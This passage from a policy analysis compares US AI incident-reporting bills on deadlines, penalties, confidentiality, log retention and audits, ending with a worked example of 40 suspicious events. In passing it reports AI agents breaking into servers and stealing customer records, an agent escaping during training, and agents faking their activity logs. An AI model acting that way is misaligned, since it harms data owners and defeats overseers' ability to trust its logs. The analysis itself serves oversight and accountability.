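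Regulators could also make lies easier to identify by requiring a developer to state how many suspicious events it found, how many it left out of the report, and why. A developer that misjudged an event would then have disclosed its judgment, while one that wanted to hide the event would have to give a false number or reason. Both bills let the Commerce Department add such questions. The extra paperwork would be a nuisance, and plaintiffs might use a list of excluded events against the developer if they could get it.

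### When the deadline starts

The AI Incident Reporting Act gives a developer seven days to report from when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that a reportable incident has occurred. The FRONTIER Act, much like New York's law, allows 72 hours from when the developer learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief. Because both deadlines depend on what the developer knows or believes, neither starts if the developer never reads the evidence.

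A deadline that ran from when the developer should have known would solve that problem and encourage developers to read new logs, but it could discourage them from searching old ones. Suppose an agent breaks into a server in January and competent monitoring would have revealed it in February. A developer that first opens its logs in September discovers that its report is about 200 days overdue. At $1 million a day, the maximum in the FRONTIER Act, it could owe about $200 million. If it leaves the logs closed, it owes the same amount in theory, but the government is much less likely to find out.

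The regulator could waive most of the late-reporting penalty when a developer finds an old incident itself and reports it within a few weeks. The EPA's Audit Policy similarly allows 21 days from discovery. A complete waiver would weaken the incentive to read logs promptly. A small fixed charge, like the one the EPA set for overdue chemical studies, would preserve some of that incentive without deterring developers from searching old logs.

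### First reports and corrections

The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume the company already knows the cause. The AI Incident Reporting Act deals with this fairly well. The first report needs to include only what the developer knows at the time, and the developer must send supplements as it learns more. The FRONTIER Act lets developers amend their reports. Under the NRC's policy, correcting an error early enough generally prevents a penalty for it, but neither bill promises this.

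A law could, for example, give developers 30 days to correct a good-faith report without penalty, as long as nobody else had pointed out the error first. Until the correction, though, the government and other developers might rely on a wrong account. Some companies would also file an almost empty report and use the 30 days to finish it. The regulator could limit both problems by requiring a few facts immediately, such as which outside systems the AI agent involved reached and whether it is still running.

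### Protecting the report without hiding the facts

Developers often worry more about lawsuits and enforcement over the incident itself than about candor penalties. Of the two bills, only the AI Incident Reporting Act addresses this. Courts may not admit a developer's report as evidence against the developer, and plaintiffs may not obtain it. The same protection covers material the developer created for the "sole purpose" of preparing the report. Governments may not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, except to prevent a danger to the public or enforce the reporting duty. The developer remains liable for the incident if others can prove their case with information they obtained independently.

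Suppose a company discovers that an AI agent stole its customers' records. It can still demand the agent's logs from the developer, because the developer didn't create them to prepare a report. It can probably also demand an engineer's analysis of what went wrong, if the engineer wrote it partly to fix the problem. Lawyers might therefore advise a developer to write a frank analysis for the government and a vaguer one for its own engineers, which would protect the developer but make the problem harder to fix. Extending the protection to every internal analysis would avoid this, but victims would lose some of their best evidence of negligence.

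A victim also has to know about the intrusion before it can ask for anything. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't noticed the intrusions. The AI Incident Reporting Act exempts reports from public-records laws and doesn't require the developer to notify victims. The federal guidance recommends coordinating with affected parties but can't compel it. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

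Congress could keep the protection and require developers to tell each victim what the agent accessed and when. Notifying victims would bring back some of the lawsuits the protection is meant to prevent, so a few developers might still prefer not to investigate. Without the notice requirement, the law would encourage companies to report a theft to the government while the owner of the stolen data remained unaware.

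The FRONTIER Act takes nearly the opposite approach. It restricts access to incident reports but doesn't prevent anyone from using them in court. State attorneys general can opt in to receive the reports, and those who do can sue for violations of the Act's reporting rules. They could also still enforce their general consumer-protection laws. A group of attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, so a developer's lawyers would have to assume that a report could go directly to an opponent in court. Victims and the public would probably learn more under this bill if developers still investigated their safety risks as thoroughly.

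### Who should receive the reports

Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the Commerce Department both receives the reports and imposes the fines. The FRONTIER Act puts the federal and state attorneys general in charge of fines, but sharing the reports with the states undoes much of the separation between those two roles.

SAFE separates reporting from enforcement by allowing governments to take part only as "non-controlling observers". A pilot who reviewed the draft for CircleID objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, which receives pilots' reports and has no commercial interest in them. Companies might withhold a lesson as unsafe to publish when it was merely embarrassing. The pilot proposes keeping reports confidential but making the lessons public, with narrow and reviewable exceptions.

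A reader objected that SAFE would have no leverage over AI companies comparable to the radar that tracks pilots. The pilot conceded this but said SAFE would at least provide a common system of record. The objection applies to any separate recipient, public or private. A body that can't punish anyone may hear more from companies willing to talk, but it can't make the others report.

A regulator could use two channels, one for mandatory reports of serious incidents, which would go to an enforcer, and one for near misses, which would go to someone else. Wei and Heim compared reporting in nine safety-critical industries and discuss both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. The Frontier Model Forum already runs a private version of the second channel. In March 2025, its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use this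 information only for safety and security. The Forum says the sharing has led to concrete improvements but gives no figures, and the lessons have so far gone mainly to six large companies.

The Forum also says that sharing information should not trigger a duty to report it, because companies would otherwise share less. That is reasonable for a near miss, but for a serious incident the law would have to specify that sharing through the voluntary channel doesn't satisfy or cancel the mandatory duty to report. Otherwise a company could share a break-in there as a lesson learned and not report it to the enforcer.

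### Keeping the logs and reading them

GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve. Preserving data costs developers less than reading all of it, and the requirement gives them less reason to avoid looking for problems, because an auditor, regulator or plaintiff can read the logs later. Preserved logs also help to identify whose agent caused an incident, which is another problem the brief recommends that regulators address. The reader who commented in CircleID describes how researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba mistook an escape by their own agent for an ordinary security breach until they compared the times of firewall alerts with the agent's training records.

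Neither bill explicitly requires developers to keep agent logs. The Commerce Department could demand records under the AI Incident Reporting Act, but a developer that had deleted them would have little to hand over. A rule requiring developers to preserve logs would also have drawbacks, because logs can contain customers' private data and a large archive could attract thieves. Developers would also dislike storing evidence for people who may sue them, though that evidence would help victims.

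The FRONTIER Act comes closer to imposing a duty to investigate. It would require large developers to follow a published framework that covers how they identify critical safety incidents, and the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these frameworks. For example, the department could require a monthly review of agent logs, a decision California leaves to the developer.

A duty to red-team needs more care, because tests can cause the harm they are meant to detect, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's cybersecurity tests did. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that both people and AI systems test safeguards, but that AI systems do so only where an agent that exceeded its instructions couldn't harm critical systems. A law that rewarded developers for running more tests, or more aggressive ones, could cause more accidents.

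Regulators could also give developers a financial incentive to investigate. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers joining a reporting program pay a deposit, which they get back gradually if they take part in good faith. If the regulator returned part of the deposit after each completed log review, whatever the review found, a developer would lose money by skipping a review but not by finding a problem. The regulator would still have to check that each review was genuine.

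### Outside checks

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they follow their frameworks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed organization to assess them at least every six months. That organization would send each report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer couldn't quietly fix what the assessor had found. Employees might respond by telling assessors less, as some nuclear companies did with NRC inspectors in the 1980s.

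Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors will refuse to examine the riskiest systems because a lawsuit could cost far more than their fee. Outside researchers also risk losing their accounts if their tests break a developer's terms of service. The proposed safe harbor would protect both groups if they test in good faith, disclose responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Developers could offer much of this protection by contract without waiting for a law.

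The proposal warns against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm. The FRONTIER Act partly creates such a gap. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed assessor only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. They could still sue the developer, but it might cite a favorable assessment as evidence that it took reasonable care.

An outside check also can't guarantee that a developer has hidden nothing. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels technically and organizationally infeasible for now. Checking that a log review took place and repeating part of it is less demanding.

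### Forty suspicious events

Suppose a developer reviews a month of agent logs and finds 40 suspicious connections to outside computers. It promptly reports 38 as break-ins or attempted break-ins and leaves out the other two. Six weeks after the review, a hosting company discovers that an agent copied its customers' records during those two connections. The developer then reports both connections immediately.

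In one version, an engineer honestly mistook the two connections for routine software updates. In another, a manager recognized the thefts and deliberately removed them from the report. In a third, the developer never opened the logs, so it reported nothing until the hosting company called.

The table compares the two bills with a rule that combines several of the choices above. It assumes that a break-in counts as loss of control under the FRONTIER Act, that each omitted event is a separate violation, and that the violation continues every day until the developer reports it. The figures are maximums for reporting the two thefts late.

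| | Honest omission | Deliberate omission | Logs never reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably no penalty | $140 million | No penalty |
| FRONTIER Act | $78 million, if the logs showed enough to identify a break-in | $78 million | No penalty for the late report, but possibly one for breaking a promise to review logs |
| Combined rule | No penalty if the review was reasonable and the correction prompt | A severe penalty for false information | A smaller penalty for failing to review, even if the logs contained nothing |

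Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the manager's report is 35 days late for each theft, with a penalty of up to $2 million a day. The engineer never believed that the two events were break-ins, so the seven-day deadline in that version probably starts when the hosting company reveals that they were. The FRONTIER Act's deadline starts when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief, whether or not anyone forms that belief. Under that act, the report is 39 days late for each theft in both the honest and the deliberate versions, with a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The manager may also have committed the separate crime of lying to a federal agency.

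Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer that read its logs and misjudged two events risks a penalty of up to $78 million, though a court would probably not impose the maximum for an honest mistake. The developer that read nothing may owe nothing for its silence. Critics of harsh penalties predict this result. The AI Incident Reporting Act treats the honest developer better, but it doesn't punish the one that never looked.

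The combined rule would require the developer to report that it found 40 events and excluded two because it thought they were software updates. In the honest version, only the judgment about those two events is wrong, and the developer can correct it. In the deliberate version, the manager has to invent that explanation or claim that the review found only 38 events. In the third version, the developer has broken a duty to review its logs, so the regulator can penalize it without proving that anyone suspected a theft.

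Investigators would still have to decide which version was true. The engineer's notes from the time of the review would be better evidence than the odds of leaving out exactly the two thefts by chance. If the developer had chosen two of the 40 events at random to omit, those odds would be one in 780. Such low odds wouldn't establish a cover-up, because engineers don't sort events at random. An agent hiding a theft will try to make it look routine, and OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs.

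The list of exclusions would also make an outside check much easier, because an auditor could examine the two events the developer had left out and might identify the thefts weeks before the hosting company did. Without the list, an auditor who reexamined ten of the 40 events at random would have only a 44% chance of picking at least one of the two thefts.

In every version, the hosting company can sue over the stolen records, and its case depends heavily on whether the developer's logs still exist. If the developer deletes them after 30 days, the hosting company has only its own records. If the law requires the developer to keep them, the hosting company can obtain them in the lawsuit, even if the developer's report to the government stays confidential. In the honest version, it can also use the logs to question whether a competent engineer would have mistaken a theft for a software update.
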